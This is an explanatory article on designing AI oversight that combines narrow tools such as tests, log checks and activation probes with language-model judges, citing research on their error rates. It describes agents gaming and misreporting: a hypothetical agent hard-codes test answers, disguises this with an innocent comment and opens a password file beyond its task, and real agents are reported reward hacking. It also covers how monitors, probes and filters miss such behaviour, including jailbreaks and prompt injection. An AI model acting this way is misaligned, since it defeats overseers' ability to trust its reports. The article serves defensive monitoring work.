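# Combining narrow trusted tools with general model judgment in AI oversight

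## What narrow tools and general judges are, and four ways to join them

AI oversight means tracking what an AI system does and stepping in when it does something it should not. It is most needed for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Oversight of agents usually uses two kinds of component. Narrow tools, such as a test suite or a search through a command log, each answer one question about the agent's behaviour. A general judge is a language model that reads the record of the agent's work and gives a verdict on it. An organisation that uses both has to decide how to join them, and in particular which one to follow when they disagree.

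Using a language model as a monitor is now common practice, alongside traditional security and network monitoring, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The monitor reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text that the agent writes as it works), or both. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a monitor should catch mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies.

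### One session under four checks

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in its billing software and to leave customer data alone. The agent reports success, but it never found the error. Instead, it added a branch that recognises the amounts in the test suite and returns the expected totals, and described the branch in a comment as a fallback for legacy invoices. It also opened a file of database passwords that it didn't need for the task.

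The test runner executes 212 tests and reports that all pass. The report is correct, but it covers only those 212 inputs, so a repaired function and a function that recognises the test inputs produce the same result.

The log check compares every command with a list of protected files. It returns one match, the password file, with a line number. It has no access to the request, so it cannot determine whether the agent had a good reason to open the file. It would also have missed a copy of the passwords under a name not on the list.

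An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. These activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes for every word or piece of a word it processes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) train a probe on labelled examples, using the activations from one layer in the middle of the model. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies the numbers by learned weights and averages over the whole text to give a single score. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe, which the team at Google DeepMind estimates takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model classifier. On the billing session, the probe returns 0.83, above its alarm threshold, with no explanation. The score also becomes less reliable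 on inputs unlike the training data, especially long prompts in Kramár and colleagues' case.

The judge receives the request, the code changes and the command log. It is the only one of the four components that can connect them and conclude that a branch returning the expected totals defeats the purpose of the request. Unlike the others, it can also be misled by the agent's comment, which gives an innocent explanation for the branch, or overlook the branch, which is a few lines in a very long record. Say the judge returns a suspicion score of 0.4 and lets the session through.

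A narrow tool is a component that answers one specific question about an AI's behaviour and that people can check on that question alone. A judge is a general language model that reads the evidence and gives a verdict. The two differ more in the breadth of the question they answer than in the technology they use. For example, a small language model that only decides whether a code change deletes a test is a narrow tool, because a few hundred labelled changes are enough to check it.

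Judges differ in what they return. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model monitors, uses two output formats. One is a bare yes or no, and the other is a verdict that must also quote evidence from the agent's solution or reasoning. A simple text search can confirm that the quoted passage exists, but deciding whether it supports the verdict still takes judgment.

A tool's finding can be an alarm, which indicates that something is wrong (like the match on the password file), or an assurance, which indicates that something is in order (like the report that all tests pass). Silence also works as an assurance if someone reads it as one. For example, the log check returned nothing about the other commands in the session, and a hurried reader may conclude that they were harmless.

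### Three meanings of "trusted"

A component is trusted when people rely on it for a stated reason. Three such reasons are common, and a design document should record which applies to each component.

One reason to trust a narrow tool is that anyone can verify its output. They can open the log at the line the log check returned and find the command there, or rerun a failing test. This is usually a better reason to trust an alarm than an assurance, because a log check that finds nothing returns no line to inspect.

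A component can also earn trust if someone has measured its error rates on cases with known answers. This is the only way a probe can earn trust, since nobody can tell whether a score of 0.83 is right by inspecting it. The measured rates hold for cases like those tested, but may not hold for others. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set probe thresholds on agent tasks to produce a 10% false alarm rate, but the rate on the test data was 18.7% to 20.0%.

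The remaining reason, which applies to models, is that people think the model is too weak to deceive its overseers. They think that even if it had a motive to hide another system's misbehaviour, it could not do so without giving itself away.

A component can have one of these properties and lack the others. The test result in the billing session can be fully verified, but nobody has measured how often a passing suite goes with an honest session. A small, old language model may be too weak to deceive anyone and still miss half of what it should catch. A judge built on a leading model may have excellent measured error rates but be too capable to count as weak. This last case is the usual one today. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is typical to use one frontier agent to monitor another. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and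 Hobbhahn, 2026) adds that developers often build the monitors from their own internal models. Its proposal for outside evaluation separates the claim that monitors would detect a rogue deployment from the claim that the monitors are trusted. That seems right, because a model capable of deception could do well on the test and behave differently afterwards. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security architecture for agents, always uses a different model from the agent as its judge to avoid bias in self-evaluation, but this is only a partial precaution because the judge isn't necessarily weaker than the agent.

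In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that people believe is safe reviews the work of a stronger model that they don't believe is safe. People can be more confident that the weaker model is honest, but it is less skilled and may not understand everything the stronger one does. However, *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor catches more of a strong agent's misbehaviour when it uses more computation on each case, and that detection improves faster with added computation when the monitor can also read the agent's chain of thought.

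### What the error rates mean when bad sessions are rare

Suppose the company runs 100,000 agent sessions, of which 100 are bad. The base rate, or the share of all cases that are bad, is 0.1%. The probe catches 90% of the bad sessions and flags 5% of the good ones. The judge catches 80% of the bad sessions and flags 1% of the good ones. These figures are invented, and the rest of the discussion uses them.

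Recall is the share of bad cases that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad. When precision is low, a large share of the alarms that people have to handle are false.

| | Probe alone | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions flagged, of 100 (recall) | 90 (90%) | 80 (80%) |
| Good sessions flagged, of 99,900 (false-positive rate) | 4,995 (5%) | 999 (1%) |
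| Precision | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 18 | 80 |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The judge on its own catches 80 of the 100 bad sessions and raises 999 false alarms, so 7.4% of its 1,079 flags are correct. At ten minutes a flag, a human team would spend about 180 hours reviewing them and would never look at the 20 bad sessions the judge missed.

The judge's precision is low because good sessions outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, not because of a fault in its arithmetic or prompt. At that ratio, even a 1% error rate on good sessions produces far more false alarms than correct detections. On a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad sessions, the same judge would have a precision of 98.8%. Readers therefore need the base rate to interpret a precision figure.

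The likelihood ratio avoids this trap because it does not depend on the base rate. It is the number of times more often a signal appears in bad cases than in good ones. For the judge's alarm, that is 80% divided by 1%, or 80. Multiplying the odds before the signal by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds that a random session is bad are 1 to 999, so after an alarm they are 80 to 999, which is the same 7.4% as before. The absence of an alarm also has a ratio, about 0.20, because the judge raises no alarm on 20% of bad sessions and 99% of good ones. It therefore reduces the risk only about fivefold, leaving about one chance in 5,000 that the session is bad.

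A false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as per check or per session. Gao points out that a probe may run many times within one task, while the burden of false alarms depends on how many tasks are flagged. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a good session contains ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In the running example, about 40,000 good sessions would be flagged instead of 4,995. The rates in the table are per session.

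A detector that returns a score is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the sessions that score 0.7 turn out bad. A calibrated detector may still be unable to tell bad sessions from good ones. In this example, where 0.1% of sessions are bad, a detector that gave every session a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The usual measure of telling cases apart is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But AUROC averages over every possible threshold, and an alarm system uses only one. In Gao's clearest case, a probe had to predict whether an agent that had just read a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output would carry it out. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases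 in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once.

### Four arrangements, and who decides in each

A probe and a judge are worth joining because they may err on different sessions. In the running example, the judge misses 20 bad sessions and the probe misses only 10, so the probe must flag at least 10 of the bad sessions that the judge misses.

Combining two sources that make different errors does not guarantee better accuracy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared panels of human raters with AI models on 3,957 oversight questions. The panels were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%, but on different questions, so choosing perfectly between them would have given 78.0%. The team then tried 260 configurations of methods that choose using confidence scores. Even with the best-performing policy picked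 for each configuration, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. The gain depends on how the sources are combined, and there are four basic ways to combine tools with a judge.

#### A hard rule

Code outside the judge acts on a tool's finding, and the judge cannot overturn that finding. If the log check finds a write to the customer database, the session fails, whatever explanation the agent offers. The judge decides everything the tool doesn't check.

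*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) divides the work this way to score agent behaviour in experiments. Deterministic checks handle violations that show up directly in tool arguments, execution results or changes to the environment. A language-model judge handles violations that depend on what the request meant or what content an action affected. A run counts as unsafe if the agent executed even one violating action.

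A hard rule repeats every mistake its tool makes, so it suits tools with verifiable output. It should also normally act on only one of the tool's possible results. For example, it makes sense to fail any session with failing tests, but clearing any session with passing tests would have cleared the billing session.

#### A cascade

In a cascade, a check that takes little compute decides which cases go to one that takes more. *SafeHarness* applies rules first, and only the tool calls that the rules escalate reach its model-based tiers. Kramár and colleagues use a probe with two thresholds. The probe clears inputs that score at or below the lower threshold and flags those that score at or above the upper one. The language model runs only on inputs that score in between, and its decision on those is final.

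Which component makes the final decision therefore depends on the case. The probe decides the cases that its scores mark as easy, whether or not they are, and the judge never receives a session that the probe has cleared. Cascades can have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of internal monitoring that run from activation probes through a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation to a human response.

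#### Score fusion

Score fusion combines several scores with a formula. A designer can choose the formula's weights, or a program can learn them from labelled cases. In the billing session, the judge's score was 0.4, the probe's was 0.83, and the log check's match counts as 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined score is 0.65. This is above an alarm threshold of 0.6, so the session is flagged, although the judge alone let it through. With weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the score is 0.49 and the session passes.

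Here a formula determines the final decision, rather than the tools or the judge. The decision therefore depends on the people who chose the weights and threshold, and on the data they used. A reviewer who wants to know why the system flagged a session gets only a weighted sum as an explanation.

#### Tool findings in the judge's prompt

The judge can also read the tools' findings as part of its evidence before deciding. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, study this arrangement with a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. For each sensitive operation in a function, the analyser records which safety checks hold on every path to it. The model reads these results alongside the code in its prompt and decides whether the function is vulnerable.

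Because the judge makes the final decision, this is the most flexible of the four arrangements and the hardest to predict. The judge can fail by over-trusting a tool or by wrongly overriding one. Over-trust means following a tool that is wrong when other evidence available to the judge shows the error, for example accepting a note that the code checks a length when the code in the same prompt contains no such check. An override is any verdict against a tool's finding, whether right or wrong. The judge would be right to override the log check if the request had told the agent to open the password file, but wrong to override it because of a comment the agent wrote itself.

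Prompt writers try to steer between the two. The judge prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) supplies a log of evidence from an earlier triage step, with a warning that an empty log "is not proof of safety". Under the same prompt, a severe finding may force a minimum score of 4, but only under six conditions, including direct observation of the risky action and the absence of a timely defence that prevented it. The judge itself applies these conditions, so the minimum is not a hard rule. To take the final decision away from the judge, a builder would have to move the minimum score into program code.

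### Automation bias, the human precedent

People have worked with fallible automated aids for decades, and aviation researchers were the first to describe what tends to go wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), following earlier work, defines automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

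Lyell and colleagues measured both by asking 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Every list of medicines contained one that was dangerous for that patient. Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts reduced this to 8.3%. When the system failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one, they missed the dangerous one in 77.8% of scenarios. They also refused the safe medicine in 64.3% of those scenarios, compared with 7.4% without alerts. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, had instructions to double-check them, and could do so using a drug reference in the system. One weakness of the design is that the missing alert and the false alarm always came together, so some of the missed dangers may be due to distraction by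 the false alarm and not to trust that the system would flag any danger.

Expertise reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

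Average accuracy can hide the harm done by model assistance. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters who saw three candidate answers from a model scored 61.7% overall, close to the 62.5% of raters without help. But on the questions the model got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. The comparison does not prove that the assistance caused the drop, but the drop matters because an overseer is supposed to catch the model's mistakes.

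Assurances from a tool may be more dangerous than alarms. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. Liu and Gao put language models in the position of the human user, reading a tool's output. In their experiments, false assurances swayed the models' verdicts more than false alarms did.

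## Choosing the tools and writing down what each one proves

Before choosing a narrow tool, a builder should write down the exact claim each possible output supports. That claim is usually narrower than the output suggests. In the billing session, "all tests pass" covers only 212 inputs, and the absence of log-check flags on the other commands covers only a list of file names.

### The kinds of tool and their claims

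The table counts any output that is not an alarm as silence, including a pass or an acceptance.

| Tool | What an alarm supports | What silence supports | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | The code fails on at least one input that the agent never had | The code gives the expected results on those inputs | Rerun the test and check its expected answer |
| File-change detection | A protected file changed or disappeared | The protected files match their saved copies | Compare the two copies |
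| Record lookup | The record contains a forbidden entry or lacks a required one | The search found no such problem in the record | Open the entry or repeat the search |
| Proof checker | The submitted proof does not establish the theorem, which may still be true | The theorem follows from the listed assumptions | Run a second checker and read the theorem |
| Static analyser | The code contains a pattern that a rule forbids | No rule in the set matches the code | Read the flagged line |
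| Trained classifier | The text scores above a threshold set on labelled examples | The text scores below it | Measure error rates on labelled cases |
| Activation probe | The model's activations score above such a threshold | They score below it | Measure error rates on labelled cases |
| Small fine-tuned judge | A model with measured error rates answered yes to one question | It answered no | Measure error rates and check any passage it quotes |

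Held-out tests, file-change detection, record lookups and proof checkers are normally deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Their alarms are easy to verify, but a true alarm may not show misconduct.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured this gap for reward hacking, which means reaching a scored target in a way that defeats its purpose. They gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems, with test files that the agents could read and edit, and held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test and failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacks, and three were heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work on many inputs without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. So a failed held-out test shows that the code is wrong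 on some input, if the test itself is right, but someone still has to find out why. Passing is weaker evidence, because three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones.

The file-change check fired on six runs of Google's Gemini CLI. In five of them, the agent deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed, apparently because its training rewarded cleaning up temporary files. In the sixth, it removed the time limit from the script, although its solution was also correct under the original script. All six alarms correctly reported a changed file, but none of the six solutions needed the change. Codex and Claude Code hard-coded test answers without touching the test files, so the check did not flag them.

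A record lookup is only as good as the record. If the agent can edit the log, the absence of an entry proves little.

The weak point in using a proof checker is the theorem, which can leave out a requirement. Gabor and colleagues recall that GenProg, an early program-repair system, was given the task of sorting a list. The verifier checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg returned an empty list. A formal proof that the output is in order would also be valid for the empty list.

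Each alert from a static analyser gives a line and a rule, so a reader can confirm the match in seconds. But whether the pattern is dangerous often depends on context that the rule doesn't contain.

A trained classifier or activation probe may have learned an accident of its training data, and its score does not reveal this. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) builds probes that people can read. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into features that often match recognisable concepts, and each probe joins a few of these features with logical operations such as AND and NOT. Over 24 tasks, the probes averaged 3.8 features and 80.49% accuracy, and reading their rules exposed shortcuts in the datasets. That accuracy is too low for an alarm on rare events. If the error rate were the same for good and bad sessions, such a probe would raise about 19,500 false alarms in the running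 example. These probes are more useful for finding out what a probe learns from a dataset.

A small fine-tuned judge is a language model trained further on labelled examples to answer one question. It may quote a passage to support its answer, but a builder still needs to know its error rates, as with a classifier.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound for a given fault if every program it passes is free of that fault. It is complete if it passes every program that is free of the fault, so that all its alarms are real. A sound checker therefore has a recall of 100% for its stated fault, and a complete checker has a false-positive rate of zero. Some writers on bug-finding tools swap the two words, so a design document should define them.

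Henry Rice proved in 1953 that, for most questions about what a program will do when it runs, no procedure can answer correctly for every program. An analyser that always returns an answer must therefore miss some faults or raise some false alarms.

As a result, a tool's flag can be strong evidence while the absence of a flag is nearly useless, or the reverse. Suppose a check flags 10 of the 100 bad sessions and none of the 99,900 good ones. Every flagged session is bad, but so are 90 of the 99,990 unflagged ones, so the absence of a flag lowers the risk only from 0.100% to 0.090%. Now suppose an analyser flags all 100 bad sessions and 40% of the good ones. The 59,940 sessions it leaves unflagged are all good, but a flag raises the risk only from 0.1% to 0.25%. The check could serve as a hard rule only for failing sessions, and the analyser only for clearing them.

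"Sound" and "complete" apply only to the stated fault. Comparing a file with its saved copy is sound and complete for detecting whether the file differs, but neither sound nor complete for detecting whether the agent cheated.

### How a blind spot becomes the system's limit

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, studied what happens when a system relies on the absence of alerts from an analyser. They fed alerts from static analysers to three language models that were writing Python code. They used separate evidence to check whether the programs were secure: security tests on one benchmark, live attacks on another, and, on the third, a language-model judge that they compared with human labels.

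On SecEvalPlus, the benchmark with security tests, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs failed at least one security test. The analysers flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs, because many of the weaknesses have no pattern in the code that a rule could match. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the models, the figures imply that a working program had about a 61.5% chance of being insecure when the analysers flagged nothing, compared with 62.0% for all its working programs.

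Human developers can make up for such gaps with review and testing. But when a model revises code only in response to alerts, no step checks for weaknesses the rules don't cover. Even if the model fixed every flagged weakness, more than 94% of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus would remain unchanged.

Measuring success with the same analyser hides the problem. Lunghi and colleagues also used RiskyPy, a benchmark of tasks chosen because analysers flag their solutions. Four analyser-guided methods significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but only 2 showed a significant gain under the independent security judge. A company that evaluated its own oversight system by counting alerts could make the same mistake.

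The alerts could also be uninformative. On BaxBench, a benchmark of web server applications, attacks succeeded against 41.0% of DeepSeek's working applications and 38.6% of the flagged ones. That gives an alert a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, where 1 means no information. The most frequent alert flagged servers that accept connections on every network address, a setting the task required. The models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, although their prompt told them to put the task first. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such alerts before they reach the model, which requires someone to write down beforehand where each rule does not apply.

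### A written statement for each tool

A short statement for each tool can record these limits. It needs five fields: claim, coverage, known blind spots, measured error rates and date. Here is an example, with invented figures, for a check that detects edited test files in the billing software.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Alarm: at the end of the session, at least one protected file is missing or differs from the copy saved at the start. Silence: every protected file matches its saved copy. |
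| Coverage | The file with the 212 tests, the script that runs them and its settings file. The check compares hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents. |
| Known blind spots | Edits that the agent reversed before the end. Edits to files outside the list, including code that the tests import. Answers hard-coded in the billing software. Whether the request allowed the edit. |
| Measured error rates | For the claim itself: detected 200 of 200 planted edits, with no false alarms in 1,000 sessions without edits. As a sign of cheating: 6 of 40 alarms on real sessions were correct. |
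| Date | Measured on 1 December 2026. Repeat after any change to the agent, the file list or the layout of the project. |

The check would flag nothing in the billing session, because the agent put the expected totals in the billing software and left the tests alone. A reviewer with this statement could see that the lack of a flag is not evidence against that kind of cheating.

The statement needs two error rates, one for the tool's claim and one for the conclusion people want to draw from it. This check is almost perfect at detecting edits, but only 15% of its alarms on real sessions involved cheating. Listing only the error rate for detecting edits could lead a judge to treat every edit as misconduct.

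The statement should also give the number of cases tested. When a tool makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For a tool with no false alarms in 1,000 sessions, the rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean about 300 false alarms across the 99,900 good sessions. With a hash comparison, unlike a probe, a builder can rely on knowing how the tool works as well as on its test results.

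### Would a general model do better alone?

A general model can read the whole session and understand more of it than any narrow tool, so a builder may doubt, with good evidence, that the tools are worth the trouble.

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, tested specialised products that screen chatbot prompts for misuse, and reported the results in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. Its benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 plain prompts, split equally between benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions rewritten as jailbreaks, which are designed to get past a model's safeguards. Half of the score depends on false positives on benign prompts, a quarter on detecting plain harmful prompts and a quarter on detecting harmful jailbreaks. Recent general models, given little more than an instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or benign, scored higher than the specialised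 products. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, detected none of the plain harmful prompts in some dangerous categories, such as malware.

Part of this failure comes from a mismatch between what the tools claim to detect and what they were tested on. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard specialise in jailbreaks and similar attacks, so they were not built to detect a plain question about making a bomb. Some products also flagged every request in a jailbreak template, even one for a hot chocolate recipe. That flag is correct as a sign of a jailbreak template but wrong as a sign of a harmful request. CeSIA argues that a real misuse filter has to handle a wide range of threats, which is fair if a customer relies on one product for everything. Disguising a prompt with base64, a simple text encoding, is also a jailbreak, so the mismatch does not excuse LLM Guard's 0% detection rate on those prompts.

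CeSIA ran these tests in January and February 2025 on a handful of products. General models have improved greatly since then, so the case for using them is probably stronger now. The best specialised product in the comparison, NeMo, was a wrapper around a general model. CeSIA also points to Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are language models fine-tuned on examples generated from written rules. In Anthropic's automated tests, these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%, though CeSIA had no access to test them. So for questions about meaning, a small fine-tuned judge is likely to be a better narrow tool than a classifier that matches surface patterns.

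*EvilGenie* supports the same conclusion for code. On problems with unambiguous test cases, GPT-5 as a judge caught every known reward hack and raised one false alarm, and held-out tests added very little. However, people fully reviewed only 27 problems, nearly all because a detector had flagged them, and spot-checked the rest, so a hack that every detector missed could have gone uncounted. The data for comparing judges contained just 12 reward hacks. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges did substantially worse on larger software projects.

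Narrow tools still have several advantages, one of which is that they need less computation. CeSIA acknowledges that screening every prompt with a general model can nearly double the computation required.

Another is repeatability. A hash comparison gives the same result every time. Lunghi and colleagues had to run their experiments on hosted models three times because the outputs varied even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Rewording the prompt can change the results far more. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B caught 5.4% of the proposals that experts had judged unsound. With a more aggressive prompt it caught 55.6%, but the share of sound proposals it recognised fell from 100% to 74.4%. Newer models may be steadier, but a builder should retest a judge after every change to its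 prompt.

Tools can also catch what the judge misses, if their errors are independent of the judge's. In the running example, such a probe would catch 18 of the 20 bad sessions that the judge misses. Independence is more likely when a tool uses evidence that the judge doesn't have. In *EvilGenie*, both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case, and the judge's prompt did not include the test cases. Gabor and colleagues add that held-out tests are less vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions manipulate a model that reads them. A text classifier that reads the same material as the judge and understands less of it is the weakest candidate by this standard, and the main reason to keep one is its low cost.

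General judgment also has limits that a model's other abilities don't predict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs with confident ratings and a clear gap between the scores, and estimated that another researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Two other models that led on general agent benchmarks scored near chance. Almost all the models tested were within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could explain their scores.

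The margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points, so their ranking means little. Fable 5 also reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

These results show that a builder can't infer a judge's reliability on one question from its success on others. They don't show that tools would do better, since no narrow tool can pick the better research proposal either. But checking whether a test file changed or a command opened the password file requires no general judgment, and a builder who gives such questions to tools has fewer kinds of judge verdicts to measure.

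## Testing a detector outside the data it was built on

The error rates in a tool's written statement describe its performance on the data used to measure them. When the data a detector receives in use differs from the data it was built on, the difference is called a distribution shift. Some probes keep most of their accuracy under such a shift, and others lose nearly all of it. Results on the original data don't show which will happen, so a builder has to test the detector on different data.

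### How training picks a feature

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build a linear probe. The builder runs texts labeled harmful or harmless through the language model, records the activations at one layer, and averages them over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each text to get one list of numbers, z, per text. The probe's raw score, s = w₀ + w·z, is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns s into an estimated probability that the text is harmful. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

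Only the labels in this procedure refer to harm, so a probe can learn any property that separates the two groups of examples. Suppose the billing company trains a probe on 500 bad sessions from a team of testers, who all wrote long requests, and 500 good sessions from customers, who wrote short ones. A probe that measured only the length of the request would get nearly every example right. It would also pass a test on sessions drawn at random from the same 1,000, but in use it would flag customers who write long requests.

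Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with probes in *False Sense of Security*. Their probes distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with over 98% accuracy on held-back examples from the training datasets. The team then rewrote the harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When the team paraphrased the rewrites in two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original data. Training such a classifier is an easy check for anyone building a probe, because if it matches the probe, high accuracy on the benchmark doesn't show that the probe detects anything deeper.

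The feature that accompanies the label can be more abstract than phrasing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked language models factual questions, with the model either in its normal role or playing a character such as a flat-earther. Most of the earlier lie-detection probes they tested separated true answers from false ones well. But every false answer came with a role-play instruction, so a probe could identify false answers by detecting the instruction. When they placed true and false answers under the same role-play instruction, one probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.901 to 0.328. That is worse than guessing, and means the probe usually rated a true answer as more likely to be a lie than a false one.

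A further test, in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it, pointed to a cause. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and many were apparently detecting disobedience, which tends to accompany lying in models trained to be honest. The team then trained a plain linear probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely, and it scored 0.976 under the shared role-play instruction, so fixing the problem took better data but not a more complex probe. Other confounding features probably remain, since on Gemma 4 one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all the tests for known confounders but only 0.171 under the shared instruction.

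The model's activations may contain a more general signal than the one a probe learns in training. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other deception datasets, where its AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.87. Probes trained on those datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95. Restricting the original probe to about 8 to 15 well-chosen directions in the activations nearly closed the gap on the two harder datasets. However, choosing the directions required labelled examples from the new datasets, which a builder doesn't have for a shift they didn't foresee.

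### Five kinds of shift

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks bad cases above good ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.2 to every score leaves it unchanged. But if the alarm threshold is fixed, the same addition pushes some good sessions above it and causes false alarms. A builder therefore has to check separately how a shift in the data affects the ranking and how it affects which sessions cross the threshold.

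| Shift | Example | Effect on AUROC | Effect at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | From billing software to medical software | Falls if the probe relied on topic words | False alarms rise if harmless text on the new topic scores higher |
| Format | From chat messages to command logs | Falls, sometimes below 0.5, if format went with the label in training | Scores may all move up or down together |
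| Context length | From 1,000 tokens to 900,000 | Falls if a short bad passage no longer affects the score much | Averaging tends to cause misses, and taking the maximum tends to cause false alarms |
| Monitored model | The company upgrades its agent | Unknown until someone tests the probe on the new model | The old threshold has no meaning for the new scores |
| Base rate | Bad sessions fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | None | Recall and false-positive rate stay the same, but precision falls |

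The entry for base rate assumes that only the proportion of bad sessions changes. In practice, several properties of the data change at once. A new client may bring a new topic, longer sessions and a different proportion of bad ones.

Suppose a shift lowers the probe's recall in the running example from 90% to 60% and raises its false-positive rate from 5% to 20%.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
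|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions flagged, of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Good sessions flagged, of 99,900 | 4,995 | 19,980 |
| All sessions flagged | 5,085 | 20,040 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 18 | 3 |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.11 | 0.5 |

The probe now produces four times as many flags and finds a third fewer of the bad sessions. The absence of a flag is also much weaker evidence that a session is fine. The share of unflagged sessions that are bad has risen from about one in 9,500 before the shift to one in 2,000, so an unflagged session is now only half as likely to be bad as one that no tool has checked.

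Whether a new threshold would help depends on how well the probe still ranks bad sessions above good ones. If the scores of good and bad sessions follow bell curves of equal width, the original error rates imply an AUROC of 0.98 and the new ones imply 0.78. Raising the threshold until the probe flags only 5% of good sessions would reduce recall to 29%, so this probe needs better training data. If the shift had instead raised all scores equally, the AUROC would still be 0.98. Recall would be 98% at a false-positive rate of 20%, and a new threshold would restore the original performance.

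### New topics and formats

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that probes can generalise. Its probes detect conversations in which a mistake could cause significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples in varied tones, lengths and languages, and the team removed examples that could be classified from a single word such as "minor". On six outside datasets, including medical notes and records of tool use, the probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91.

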